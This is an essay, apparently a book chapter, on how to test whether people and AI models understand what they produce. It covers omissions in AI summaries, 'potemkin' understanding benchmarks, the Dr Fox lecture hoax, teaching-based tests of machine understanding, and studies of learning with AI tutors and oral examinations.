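Most checks on a summary test whether the source supports each of its sentences, so they can't reveal what the summary omits. This is a serious gap in medicine. According to *OmitEHR* (2026), a study of AI summaries of patients' records, missing information is now the most common failure found in evaluations. The study's program learned from older summaries which sentences clinicians tend to include, then flagged any that an AI summary lacked. Two doctors reviewed the flags for 25 hospital admissions and found an average of 5.6 omissions per summary that at least one of them confirmed as clinically meaningful.

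Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026), in *COVERAGE-TRACE*, propose a neater way to detect omissions, which reverses the altered-text test. They change one fact in the source, keep the summary as it is, and measure how much the summary's probability falls under a model. If we change "over 50" to "over 30" in the nap abstract, a summary that mentions the over-50s should become much less probable, while the probability of one that leaves them out should hardly change. The method shows whether a summary covers a fact, but somebody still has to decide which facts it should cover.

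Asking a model to find the omissions works less well. Models did badly on *AbsenceBench* (2025), which tested whether they could tell what someone had removed from a document when they had both versions. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) recounts that models were very good at spotting insertions in the same kind of comparison, but their scores fell by an average of 56.9% on omissions. A likely reason is that attention works by matching text that is present, so it has nothing to match where text is missing. Marking where text was missing helped a good deal. Doctors reviewing clinical notes, by contrast, caught omissions about as often as errors. Models' difficulty with omissions is one more reason for caution about studies such as Fu's, in which models decided which summary was more complete.

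An examiner can ask a summariser what it omitted and why. For the nap trial, it could sensibly answer that it left out the number of nurses because that doesn't change the conclusion. If it gave the same reason for leaving out the result for nurses over 50, that would suggest it had missed how the result affects the conclusion. The examiner should check the answer against the paper, since a model's account of its own reasons may not match how it wrote the summary.

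*The 42 problem in AI-assisted research* (Spitale and Germani, 2026) argues that how much a summary removes matters less than whether its reader can recover what is missing. A reader told that a nap cut younger nurses' mistakes can guess that the study found something different for older nurses, and can check. If the summary leaves out "younger", the reader has no reason to check.

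## Explaining a concept and being able to use it

A teacher who doubts a pupil's summary will often ask her to explain one idea from it. If she explains it well, the teacher usually assumes that she can use it too. Hills lists these as separate abilities, but people who have one mostly have the other. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues argue in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) that language models often have one without the other.

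Mancoridis and colleagues asked GPT-4o to explain the ABAB rhyme scheme, and it correctly replied that the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. Then they gave it an ABAB poem to complete. The first line ended in "out", and GPT-4o ended the third with "soft". When they asked whether those two words rhyme, it correctly said no. They hold that no person would give this combination of answers. They call such failures potemkins, after the fake village fronts that Grigory Potemkin supposedly put up to impress Catherine the Great.

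### Why a few questions are enough for people

In this framework, a concept is a set of rules for sorting things. "Haiku" is a concept because its rules decide which poems count, whereas "Abraham Lincoln was born in 1809" is a fact. An interpretation of a concept classifies every relevant piece of text as valid or invalid. One interpretation is correct, and all the others are misunderstandings of the concept.

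No examiner can check how a student would sort every possible poem, but exams still work because people misunderstand concepts in a small number of predictable ways. Someone who thinks that a haiku has 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get all her haikus wrong in the same way. The table below gives an invented example of how four interpretations would sort four poems.

| Interpretation of "haiku" | Frog poem, 5-7-5 | Frog poem, 5-8-5 | Tax-return poem, 5-7-5 | Four-line poem titled "Haiku" |
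|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three lines of 5, 7 and 5 syllables (correct) | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Three lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables | No | Yes | No | No |
| Any three short lines about nature | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| The correct rule, plus anything titled "Haiku" | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

If people only ever held the interpretations in the top three rows, the tax-return poem would be enough to test them, because only someone with the correct interpretation accepts it. Mancoridis and colleagues call a minimal set of questions like this a keystone set. Let F_h be the set of interpretations that people can have, and f* the correct one. A set of questions S is a keystone set if no other interpretation in F_h agrees with f* on all of S, and no smaller part of S has this property.

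A model with the interpretation in the bottom row would get the tax-return poem right and the four-line poem wrong. It would have potemkin understanding, meaning that it answers a keystone set correctly while misinterpreting the concept.

An exam that is valid for people is therefore also valid for models if the interpretations that models can have, F_l, are the same as those that people can have, F_h. Models needn't make every mistake that people make, as long as they make no others. If they do make others, they can pass without understanding the concept, because nobody wrote the questions to catch those mistakes. As with summaries, inferring understanding from a good answer relies on people being unable to give one without understanding.

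### Thirty-two concepts

Mancoridis and colleagues measured how common potemkins are in seven models from 2024 and early 2025, using 12 literary techniques, nine ideas from game theory and 11 psychological biases. They took a correct definition as the keystone, and 94.2% of the models' definitions were correct. They then gave the models tasks that required using the concepts, and counted failures only for concepts that a model had defined correctly.

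| Task | What the model had to do | Published failure rate | Share of answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classify | Say whether an example fits the concept | 0.55 | About 27% |
| Generate | Write an example that also meets other conditions | 0.40 | 40% |
| Edit | Change an example so that it fits, or stops fitting | 0.40 | 40% |

The published classification rate is twice the actual error rate. Someone who answers yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin gets half of them wrong, so the team doubled the figure to make pure guessing score 1. A published rate of 0.55 therefore means that models misclassified just over a quarter of the examples. *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, has some grounds for objecting to the doubling. But it also halves the generating and editing rates, which the team hadn't doubled, and so makes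 those errors look half as large as they were. For example, Gemini 2.0 Flash failed all nine game-theory generation tasks, and its published rate there is 1.00.

The averages combine very different results across subjects. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made no mistakes when writing examples of psychological biases, while Gemini and Qwen2-VL got none of the generated games right.

A correct definition may be too weak a test of understanding, since a student can recite the quadratic formula without knowing how to use it. Mancoridis and colleagues therefore also required models to classify some examples correctly before crediting them with the concept. Models that met this stricter standard did only modestly better on ten further questions.

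### Models marking their own answers

A wrong answer could come from a consistent misunderstanding, such as taking a haiku's syllable pattern to be 5-8-5, or from having no settled idea of the concept. To tell these apart, the team asked nine models to write five examples and five non-examples of each concept, then asked each model in a separate conversation whether each of its own texts fitted the concept. If a model consistently used the 5-8-5 pattern, its judgments would always match what it had been asked to write.

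The team again doubled the rate of disagreement, so 0 means perfect agreement and 1 means agreement no better than chance. The average score was 0.22. GPT-4o scored 0.64 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.61, so each contradicted itself in nearly a third of cases. Models trained to write out their reasoning before answering did far better, with 0.03 for o3-mini and 0.04 for DeepSeek-R1.

The second procedure for measuring potemkins needs no human markers:

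1. Ask a model a multiple-choice question from MMLU, a large collection of exam-style questions.
2. If it answers correctly, ask it to write five more questions about the same concept.
3. Have it answer each new question, and also write a version of the answer with a subtle error in it.
4. In a fresh prompt, have it mark each answer as correct or incorrect.

In one example, Claude correctly answered that two people who share great-grandparents but not grandparents are second cousins. It then wrote a question in which one person says, "My dad's grandpa and your mom's grandpa were brothers." Claude correctly answered that the two are third cousins, but disagreed with that answer when marking it. The brothers' parents are great-great-grandparents of both people, one generation further back than in the first question.

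The models' marks were wrong or at odds with their answers about 31% of the time, which gives an average failure rate of 0.62 after the usual doubling. Mancoridis and colleagues call this a lower bound. The method counts a failure when a model rejects its own answer, since either the answer or the mark must be wrong, but it misses both mistakes when a model accepts its own wrong answer.

That reasoning is sound for mistakes in general, but potemkins are supposed to be mistakes that people who passed the keystone wouldn't make. One multiple-choice question with four options is a weak keystone, because a guess has a one in four chance of being right. Teachers who understand a subject also sometimes miss a subtle error when they mark. So the 0.62 is evidence that models make many mistakes about topics on which they have just answered a question correctly, but it is much weaker evidence about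 whether those mistakes are unlike ours.

### Would people have done better?

Mancoridis and colleagues didn't test people on their benchmark. They judged that it wasn't too hard for people, and printed a selection of failures that nobody who understood the concept would make. The LessWrong post calls for a human comparison and suggests that people would fail less often than the models did. That is probably right for haikus and rhymes. But the whole argument depends on definitions being a keystone for people, which could be tested.

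There is some evidence that people can explain a concept correctly and still misapply it. Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, point to earlier experiments in which people who could correctly state how to tell odd numbers from even ones often judged 798 to be odd, presumably because its first two digits are odd.

Some of the benchmark's tasks would also test a person's patience and arithmetic as much as her grasp of the concept. One asks for a game with an equilibrium in which a player chooses her first action with a given probability, say 0.3. (In an equilibrium, neither player can do better by changing strategy alone.) Her probabilities depend on the *other* player's payoffs, which have to make his two actions, left and right, equally good for him. For example, he could get 8 for left and 1 for right when she plays her first action, and 2 and 5 when she plays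 her second, since 0.3 × 8 + 0.7 × 2 and 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 5 both equal 3.8. Her own payoffs must likewise make her two actions equally good for her. An economics student who knew all this would still want to work out the numbers on paper.

The marking wasn't always right, either. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Potemkin Understanding* lists individual questions from the benchmark with the models' replies. In one, John and Alexa are deciding what to wear on a first date. If both dress up, John gets 2 points and Alexa loses 3. In every other case their payoffs are equal. The task is to make the game symmetric, so that swapping the players changes nothing. Giving them the same payoff when both dress up is enough. DeepSeek-V3 left the 2 and the −3 in place, which is a real failure. Gemini 2.0 Flash gave both players 2, which makes the game symmetric, but its reply was also marked wrong. Programs marked all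 the game-theory edits, which were about four-fifths of the editing answers. We can't tell from one bad mark how many others there are, but it is a reason to treat the 40% as approximate.

### A slip or a missing idea

GPT-4o's poem is not a clear case, because its interpretation was correct if we go by its verdict that "out" and "soft" don't rhyme, but wrong if we go by the poem itself. The framework treats an interpretation as a single function that classifies every text as an example of the concept or not, and GPT-4o seems not to have had such a function.

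*Comprehension Without Competence* (2025) describes models that can explain a procedure perfectly, such as comparing two decimals, but can't reliably carry it out. The paper counts the good explanation as comprehension, so only the competence is missing. Whether this pattern is a failure of comprehension therefore depends on how the term is defined.

Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, reply directly to the potemkin argument. They point out that there was something behind GPT-4o's facade, since it could both explain the scheme and spot the error. Because they see a model as a committee of mechanisms, they don't think one wrong answer shows that the right mechanism is absent. They list other possibilities:

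- The mechanism exists but doesn't switch on for this prompt.
- It switches on but works from a wrong description of the case.
- It gives the right answer and less reliable mechanisms outvote it.
- The model has to answer too quickly to finish the computation.

The second possibility bears on Vafa's model of Manhattan, whose routes implied a map full of impossible streets. Queloz and Beckmann report that they and a colleague recovered an accurate map from that model's activations. The model went wrong when a long trip or a forced detour made it lose track of its position on the map. For the third possibility, they cite a study of models that failed to balance brackets, in which amplifying the models' reliable mechanisms raised accuracy from about zero to nearly 100%.

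These are good reasons not to infer that the model lacks understanding, but they are less reassuring to people who use it. A model that understands a concept but can't tell when it applies can still give them wrong answers.

The easiest way to test the last possibility is to give a model time to work. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (Wenhui Chen, Jianlin Chen and colleagues, 2026), models saw a list of 15 words and a rule such as "contains a double letter". They were almost perfect at writing the rule as a computer program, but did badly when they had to list the words that fit in one go, without reasoning first. On a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both missing and extra words, the models in one family scored 0.26 to 0.48 when listing the words and 0.60 to 0.77 when judging them one at a time.

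GPT-5.1's gap between judging and listing was 0.26 without reasoning and 0.01 with it. So it already had the concept but needed to reason to apply it, as most people would with a long enough list. Reasoning helped less when there was no compact rule to follow. When the task was writing tests that decide whether a computer program is correct, reasoning cut Claude Opus's gap from 0.27 to 0.10 and left GPT-5.1's unchanged.

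### Newer models

All seven models in the original benchmark are now old. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026) is the closest thing to a re-test. It covers ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and 491 concepts. As in the incoherence test, each model produced something and then judged it. On the original test's scale, where 0 is perfect agreement and 1 is chance, scores for examples and non-examples average about 0.07 for GPT-5, 0.18 for Opus 4.5 and 0.23 for GPT-5.2. The concepts were different, so the comparison with GPT-4o's 0.64 is rough, but the improvement is large. It isn't steady, though. GPT-5.2 did worse than GPT-5, and neither matched o3-mini's 0.03 on the older set.

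Self-consistency also turned out to be a poor guide to accuracy. Mancoridis and Hitzig compared the models' consistency with how often they repeated clinical mistakes that doctors had confirmed. The more consistent models repeated more of them. This can happen because a model that represents a disease consistently but wrongly will mark its own wrong answers as correct.

*HEARSAYBENCH* (2026) tests the most recent models. It contains 400 scenarios about people's circumstances and rights, and scores each reply from 1 to 5 on grasping the situation and on reasoning about what it permits. All 15 models scored higher on grasping the situation, by 24% on average. The gap was 28 to 37% for the four weakest models and 5% for GPT-6.1-sol, which scored 4.41 and 4.17. Reading a situation isn't the same as defining a concept, so this is only indirect evidence about potemkins, but it suggests that the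 gap shrinks as models get stronger.

*When Models Know More Than They Say* (2026) found something similar for analogies. Probes trained on the activations of openly available models identified rhetorically analogous passages much better than the same models did when asked. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus, when asked, did about as well as the probes.

Rhyme is still hard for models because they learn mostly from spelling, and rhyme depends on sound. In *LLMs Got Rhythm* (2026), which tested models on modern Greek poems, Claude 4.5 identified the rhymes correctly at most 54% of the time. GPT-4o went from under 8% to 50% when it reasoned step by step. *Training Data Size Sensitivity in Unsupervised Rhyme Recognition* (2026) describes the reverse of the ABAB case, in which models that write rhymed verse well are poor at recognising rhyme. In most of the languages tested, they do far worse than a much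 simpler program.

Newer models also have trouble judging definitions. In *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology*, Ejaz, Peña and Herbold (2026) took 4,618 definitions from an international standard and made a slightly false version of each by deleting a phrase or swapping key words. They tested five models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. Except for Opus 4.6, which was too lenient, the models caught most of the false definitions but also rejected many true ones. The researchers had expected the models to recognise the true definitions and miss many of the false ones.

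Ejaz and colleagues conclude that the models are biased towards finding fault, but some of the criticism may be fair. The standard defines a hyperparameter as a variable that sets the structure of a neural network and how it is trained. Other kinds of program have hyperparameters too, so an expert could reject this definition as too narrow. A model that had only memorised the standard would have accepted the definition.

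### Changing a familiar problem

Examiners can alter familiar problems as well as texts, so that a remembered answer is wrong. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, gives the example of arithmetic in base 9, where each column counts nines instead of tens. In 27 + 35, 7 and 5 make twelve, which is one nine and 3 left over, so one writes 3 and carries 1. The answer is 63 instead of the familiar 62. Anyone who understood why carrying works could solve such problems, perhaps slowly, but in a 2024 study that the survey cites, models' accuracy fell sharply on them.

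Researchers have long tested understanding with pairs of sentences in which changing one word changes what a pronoun refers to. If a tree has fallen on a roof, "I have to get it removed" is about the tree, and "I have to get it repaired" is about the roof. Science News' *AI's understanding and reasoning skills can't be assessed by current tests* explains that a model could pick the right answer from word statistics alone, because text about repairing roofs is much more common than text about repairing trees.

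Studdiford and Lupyan's test of this kind is unusually useful because they gave it to 142 people as well as 46 models. Each item described an everyday scene and offered two ways to complete it. If Ali turns on the stove with soup on it, the soup gets warmer. If the soup is on the table instead, it gets colder. People and models mostly got the first right and did much worse on the second. They also tended to say, wrongly, that a wagon moves when Ali pushes on it while sitting in it.

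People averaged 71% on the whole test, where guessing would give 50%. The strongest models did better, with GPT-5.2 scoring 87% and DeepSeek-R1 90%. The people weren't just careless, because a second group tended to repeat their mistakes when they saw the same items later, and would defend them. Some items are ambiguous. For example, turning on the stove suggests that somebody is about to heat the soup. Even so, if these results hold, failing when one word changes is not unique to machines and does not show a complete lack of understanding.

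Models still have trouble with other altered problems. Mancoridis and Hitzig had models rewrite multiple-choice questions so that "none of the above" became the right answer, and then solve the rewritten questions. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, Opus 4.5 scored 0.31 and GPT-5.2 scored 0.13, but there were so few questions that neither score is clearly better than guessing. The errors could come from either step, since a model that rewrote a question badly may have left a correct option in it.

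*ConceptARC at Scale* (2026) tests whether a model can apply the same rule to different problems. The model sees three examples of a rule, such as one about counting or comparing objects, and then has to apply it to ten new cases. Qwen3.5-27B got at least one case right in 93% of the tasks, but all ten in only 23%. If its errors had been random and equally likely on every case, it would have needed about 86% accuracy per case to get all ten right that often, and it would almost never have failed all ten. It failed all ten in 7% of tasks. So it probably hadn't grasped some rules at all, and for many others it had something that worked on only some cases, which a single question per rule would not have shown.

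A model can answer differently from people without having misunderstood a concept. In *CogGym* (2026), people saw the numbers 15, 39 and 35 and judged whether 41 was likely to come next from the same unknown program. Only two of 11 thought so, while Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2 said yes in all ten runs because all the numbers are odd. The researchers picked this example as one of the widest disagreements they could find. It is the sort of divergence that Mancoridis and colleagues worry about, but the models' rule is not a misunderstanding.

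### What a test score still guarantees

Mancoridis and colleagues accept that a benchmark score is still informative about more questions of the same kind. If someone draws questions at random from a large pool, keeps them out of training and finds that a model gets 95% right, the model should get about 95% right on another random draw from that pool. With 400 questions, the margin of error is about two percentage points either way. This hold-out principle requires no claim about understanding and works equally well for LOOK-UP.

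On its own, a test score is evidence only about questions from the same pool. A high score on defining literary terms predicts a high score on defining more of them, but predicting how well the model will write a sonnet requires the further assumption that there are no potemkins, cases where a model explains a concept correctly but can't use it. We routinely make that assumption about people. For a model, it is safer to draw the test from the work it will actually do. For example, a hospital that wants a chatbot to apply the idea of a control group would test it on flawed trials rather than on definitions.

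The principle also fails if the model was trained on the questions. *ConceptARC at Scale* notes that the original ConceptARC puzzles have been public since 2023, so newer models may have been trained on them, and a good score may then reflect memory.

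## Giving a talk and answering questions about a result

Scientists usually find out whether a colleague understands a result by asking her to give a talk about it and then asking questions, rather than by giving her a written test. AI systems can now give talks and answer questions too.

A talk by itself gives less evidence of understanding beyond a summary than it seems to. The speaker has to choose examples, decide how long to spend on each step and put the points in an order that listeners can follow at a single hearing. Someone who does this well from a few notes probably understands the work, because it is hard to talk for forty minutes about facts that seem unconnected. But someone who reads out a colleague's script may not understand it at all. A language model writes its script with the paper in its context window, and speech software reads the script aloud, so the talk is about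 as good evidence of understanding as a long summary.

Questions add to what a talk shows about the speaker's understanding, because the audience chooses them. Turing's oral examination relied on that. But questions test the speaker only if someone in the room can tell a good answer from a bad one.

### Doctor Fox

In 1973 Donald Naftulin, John Ware and Frank Donnelly published an experiment on whether audience ratings of a lecturer mean anything. They hired an actor, Michael Fox, introduced him as Dr Myron L. Fox, an authority on applying mathematics to human behaviour, and had him lecture on "Mathematical Game Theory as Applied to Physician Education". Fox knew nothing about the subject. According to *PhDs couldn't tell an actor from a renowned scientist*, in Significance, the talk used phrases from a *Scientific American* article on game theory without conveying its meaning. Knight (1977),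 in *The Dr. Fox Effect*, adds that the script contained deliberate contradictions and references to unrelated topics, and that the researchers designed the question session the same way.

Fox gave the lecture three times, to 55 people in all. According to Armstrong (1980), they included social workers, psychologists, psychiatrists, educators and administrators, and each session allowed an hour for the talk and half an hour for discussion. The listeners asked many questions and were satisfied with the replies. According to Significance, everyone said that Dr Fox had stimulated their thinking, and 90% said that his material was well organised. Nobody spotted the hoax, and a few people said that they had read his publications.

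Naftulin's group concluded that students' satisfaction may be "little more than the illusion of having learned". Their experiment couldn't show that, because it had no control group and they never asked the listeners whether they had learned anything. Eyal Peer and Elisha Babad addressed both problems in *The Doctor Fox research (1973) rerevisited* (2014), showing the original film to university students under varied conditions. *Reevaluating 'Dr. Fox Effect,' Study Finds Students Can Spot a Nonsensical Lesson* (Kurtz, 2014) describes how they dropped the introduction that presented Fox as a world expert, reversed the wording of the questions, warned students about the tendency to agree with questionnaire statements, and tried the film on a class that had studied game theory. The ratings stayed high every time, but when Peer and Babad asked the students whether they had learned anything,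 almost all said no.

So the students enjoyed the lecture without thinking that it had taught them anything, but this doesn't show that they saw through Fox's disguise. Someone who says "I learned nothing" may have noticed that the talk was nonsense, or may believe that a brilliant man talked over her head. Peer and Babad's students also had no chance to question him, because they watched a film.

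Other experiments have found that people misjudge their own learning. Baumeister, Alquist and Vohs (2015) report four studies in which people learned facts while in an emotional state unrelated to the lesson. They rated their learning higher than people in a neutral state did, but did no better on objective tests. Discover's *Boys and girls, please open your textbooks to page 69* describes a follow-up in which 207 students watched lectures that varied in liveliness and content, then took a 26-item test. The lively lectures raised both test scores and ratings, but they made students worse at telling a full lecture from an empty one. Their ratings reflected the amount of content only when the delivery was dull.

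A chatbot is as fluent as Fox on every subject, though its answers, unlike his lecture, usually have substance. The comparison is a reason to discount the approval of an audience that doesn't know the subject. A listener who knew game theory could have exposed Fox by writing down a small game and asking him how each player should move.

### A teacher who doesn't believe her lesson

A speaker may give a sound talk that teaches the audience something the speaker doesn't know. The philosopher Jennifer Lackey argued for this in her 2008 book *Learning from Words*, using an imaginary schoolteacher called Stella. Stella is a devout Christian and, because of her faith, doesn't believe in evolution. But she thinks a teacher should present whatever the evidence best supports, so she reads reliable books, prepares sound lessons and tells her pupils that modern humans evolved from *Homo erectus*. The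 pupils believe her, and Lackey holds that they now know it, although Stella doesn't, because she doesn't believe it.

Many philosophers had thought that a speaker must know something before she can pass the knowledge on. They can reply that the biologists who wrote Stella's books know what she teaches, and that she only connects them to her pupils. This reply preserves the idea that knowledge has to start with somebody who has it, but it concedes that someone can pass knowledge on without having it. So even if a chatbot has no beliefs, the woman who asked it about her house fire can still learn the cause from it, provided that it is as reliable as Stella. Stella is reliable because she checks good sources and keeps her own opinion out of her teaching. We can judge whether a given chatbot is as reliable by its error rate.

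The case leaves open whether Stella or her pupils understand natural selection. Stella might think the theory false and still be able to explain it as well as any biology teacher and say what would happen to a moth population if the trees turned darker. Or she might be repeating a lesson plan. Her pupils might be able to apply the theory to moths, or they might be like Pritchard's boy, who could say "faulty wiring" and no more. Lackey's argument works equally well in all these versions, since it concerns only whether the pupils know a particular fact.

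Listeners may come to understand a subject from a source that doesn't understand it by making the connections themselves, as readers of an accurate summary may. *Speculative Exploration on the Concept of Artificial Agents Conducting Autonomous Research* (2023) similarly concludes that an AI scientist that brings new understanding to people must be able to explain things, but that it is unclear whether it must also understand them.

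### The teaching test

That uncertainty is a problem for the best-known proposal for testing machines by their teaching, which comes from *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence* (Krenn, Pollice and colleagues, 2022). The paper begins with an imaginary oracle that correctly predicts the result of every experiment. Scientists would be glad to have it, but they would still want to grasp how the predictions come about. To define that grasp, the paper uses a criterion from the philosophers of science Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks, who hold that scientists find a theory intelligible if they can recognise its characteristic consequences qualitatively, without exact calculation. For example, one theory says that a gas consists of fast-moving particles. If someone heats a sealed can of gas, the particles move faster and hit the walls harder and more often, so the pressure rises.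 Anyone who can see that without a formula finds the theory intelligible.

Krenn and colleagues turn this into two conditions, and treat either as enough for a machine to have gained scientific understanding. One is that it can recognise such consequences and use them in a new context. The other is that it can transfer its understanding to a human expert. The test that follows from them works like this:

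1. A teacher, who may be a person or a machine, explains a scientific theory and its characteristic consequences to a human student.
2. A human referee questions the teacher and the student separately, in various contexts.
3. The referee compares the quality of their explanations, ignoring trivial ones.
4. If the referee can't tell the two apart by quality, the teacher has scientific understanding.

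This test is much harder to pass than the one Fox's lecture passed, because the student has to answer questions the teacher hasn't heard rather than say whether she enjoyed the lesson.

Barman, Caron and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Benchmark for Scientific Understanding in Humans and Machines*, raise three objections to the test. First, a teacher who understands may have a student who learns badly. Second, a teacher and student who both understand nothing may give equally bad explanations, and the referee can't tell those apart either. Third, the test is vague about which contexts count and how good an explanation must be, so different referees would reach different verdicts. To illustrate the first two objections, suppose the referee marks each person out of 20 and can't distinguish people whose marks are within two points of each other.

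| Teacher | Teacher's mark | Student's mark before | Student's mark after | Result of the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A clear tutor | 18 | 3 | 17 | Pass |
| An expert who explains badly | 18 | 3 | 7 | No pass |
| Doctor Fox | 3 | 3 | 3 | Pass |

Fox's pass is absurd, and Krenn and colleagues surely meant the explanations to be good ones. But their rule compares the teacher only with the student, and in a footnote they set aside whether the explanations are true. Requiring a minimum mark would fix this. The expert's result is a smaller problem, because the test supports a conclusion only when a teacher passes. It matters only because Krenn and colleagues also say that a machine that truly understands something will be able to explain it and transfer it, which many brilliant people can't do. The rule also penalizes good teachers who remain better than their students, as most do. A tutor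 who scores 18 and whose student climbs from 3 to 14 has taught her a great deal, but would fail because the referee could tell them apart.

Barman's group suggest a different procedure. The student takes a test, has the lessons, then takes another test on the same material with new questions. Her gain measures how well the teacher transferred understanding, and a separate test measures the teacher's own. This is a clear improvement, mainly because it separates two things that the original test combines. Almost all the evidence about what the teacher understands comes from the teacher's own answers, since a good textbook might also take the student from 3 to 14.

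Barman and colleagues think such answers are all the evidence we need, because understanding is an ability and we can observe whether someone has it. Stuart (2025), in *A New Account of Pragmatic Understanding*, disagrees. He points out that ordinary eyesight is an ability, but nobody understands anything merely by having it. A radiologist who can see a tumour in an X-ray does understand something, because she acquired the skill through deliberate effort and deserves credit for it. Stuart thinks current AI systems can't be responsible for their skills in this way, so they lack this practical kind of understanding, and often the kinds that depend on it. He doesn't defend the premise about responsibility at length, and says he is following the majority of philosophers of AI. But a radiologist with an unearned gift can still spot real tumours. Credit matters when a university awards a degree,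 but much less to someone who wants to know whether an explanation will hold up when the circumstances change.

Krenn himself now says, with Champion (2026) in *Philosophy of Autonomous Science*, that the teaching test doesn't scale, so researchers can't use it to explore understanding across many AI systems. They also can't easily apply de Regt and Dieks's criterion directly, because it requires recognizing a theory's consequences "without performing exact calculations", and a computer program only calculates.

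Krenn and Champion also explain why they still want machines that teach. Krenn and two physicists used an AI system to design detectors for gravitational waves, which are tiny ripples in space. It found more than a dozen designs that are, at least in theory, more sensitive than those people had devised over decades. The team could confirm by calculation that the designs worked, but after half a year of analysis they still couldn't say why. In an earlier case from 2017, they did work out the idea behind a computer's solution to a problem in quantum optics, and then used it elsewhere. Krenn and Champion propose building a "Teacher AI" that would explain such discoveries with diagrams, new examples and exercises, and check its students' progress. They doubt that looking inside the machine is the best way to learn from it, since we don't examine a colleague's neurons to find out what she knows.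 That is fair advice about learning, but it doesn't answer Beckmann and Queloz, who look inside because a good explanation may come from a mechanism that rarely governs what the system does.

### What people learn from AI explanations

Experiments from 2025 and 2026 suggest that AI can help people understand, depending largely on how they use it. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues gave nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey one of two chatbots, or neither, while they practised mathematics. Students with an ordinary chatbot scored 48% higher on the practice problems than students without one, and students whose chatbot gave teacher-designed hints instead of answers scored 127% higher. On a later exam without chatbots, students who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than students who had never had one, while those who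 had used the hints scored about the same as students who had never had one. Students with the ordinary chatbot didn't realise they had learned less, and those with the hints thought they had done better than they had.

*AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning*, a study by Gregory Kestin and colleagues at Harvard, also from 2025, found a much better result. Each of 194 physics students learned one topic from an AI tutor at home and another in a class with group problem-solving. The typical gain in test scores was more than twice as large with the tutor, and the students usually spent less time on it. The tutor took them through each problem a step at a time, and its instructions contained correct worked solutions. Like Stella, it was reliable partly because someone had prepared the lesson from good sources. The experiment didn't depend on whether the tutor understood surface tension.

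People who simply read an AI-written answer seem to do worse. Shiri Melumad and Jin Ho Yun ran seven experiments with more than 10,000 participants, who learned about everyday subjects such as planting a vegetable garden either from a language model's answer or by following web links. They then wrote advice for someone else. Those who had used the model wrote shorter and more generic advice, and other people found it less helpful. They also felt that they had learned less, so they had no illusion of having learned more. Melumad and Yun argue that deeper knowledge comes from comparing sources and fitting them together, and that a ready-made synthesis spares people this work.

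In a January 2026 experiment by Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin, 52 programmers learned an unfamiliar software library. Those who could use an AI assistant averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for those who couldn't. Among those with the assistant, people who had it do the coding did badly, while people who mainly asked it about concepts did well.

In all four studies the researchers measured performance without the AI, which is the right test of what a person has retained. Someone who reads AI-made research needs a more demanding test. *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (2026) says that human understanding should, among other things, allow people to meaningfully challenge, evaluate and where necessary reject the claims put to them, and allow a research community to keep working without depending on one particular AI system. Marks on a mathematics exam are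 only indirect evidence of either ability.

### Machines that give talks and people who must explain

Software now routinely produces talks. Google's NotebookLM can turn a document into a spoken conversation between two artificial hosts, and since December 2024 listeners have been able to interrupt the hosts with questions. In 2025 researchers at the National University of Singapore published *Paper2Video*, a system that turns a paper into a complete conference video with slides, narration, a moving cursor and a speaking face. AI models answered about 10% more quiz questions correctly after watching its videos than after watching ones recorded by the papers' own authors. This is good evidence that the videos covered the papers' content, but it doesn't show whether the system could have handled a hostile question afterwards or what a human audience would have understood.

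People who publish work have begun to face tests of whether they understand it. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, requires every submission for its 2027 meeting to include a video in which an author explains the work. The programme committee's reason, given in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies*, is that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. The rule allows authors to use AI, but at least one of them must be able to explain the paper. Authors often promise something weaker. The essay *AI to Learn 2.0* (2026), for example, discloses the use of ChatGPT and Codex for drafting, translation and checking references, and its author takes responsibility for the arguments, which a person can do without being able to defend them.

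A video is better than a signature, but as with Peer and Babad's film, nobody can interrupt it. An author could read a script that a model wrote, or even use a system like *Paper2Video* to generate the face and voice. The rule probably works mostly through embarrassment, since an author who can't explain a theorem will not want her name on a video that experts can watch. A short live conversation would be far more informative, but it would take much more work for a conference that receives many hundreds of papers.

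Some universities take on the same burden with students. The University of Sydney separates supervised assessments from open ones in which students may use AI, and counts interactive oral examinations among the supervised kind. In New York, Panos Ipeirotis and Konstantinos Rizakos had noticed that students who handed in polished work often couldn't explain basic choices in it after one or two follow-up questions. So at the end of 2025 they built a voice agent, a program that talks, and had it question 36 students in a class on managing AI products about their projects for about 25 minutes each. The examinations cost around 15 dollars in total. Most of the students found the format more stressful than a written exam, but most also agreed that it tested what they understood. It makes sense to have a machine whose own understanding is disputed check whether people understand work that a machine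 helped them write, because the examiner needs no understanding beyond good questions and a reliable way of marking the answers.

### Questions that are hard to answer without understanding

Barman and colleagues sort questions into three grades. A *what* question asks for a fact, a *why* question asks for an explanation, and a *what-if* question asks how things would differ if the circumstances changed. The last kind is the most revealing. For example, suppose a speaker has just used a steel ball on a one-metre string to explain that, for small swings, a pendulum's timing depends on its length and not on how heavy its weight is.

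An example of a "what" question is "If you replace the 100-gram ball with a 200-gram one, will each swing take longer?" Anyone who was listening to the talk can answer no, and the question tests none of the abilities Hills describes.

Someone might ask the speaker why a ball's weight doesn't affect how fast it falls. She could answer that gravity pulls twice as hard on a ball with twice the mass, but that ball is also twice as hard to get moving, so the two effects cancel. She may be explaining this in her own words, which is on Hills's list, or repeating an explanation she memorised from a textbook, which isn't.

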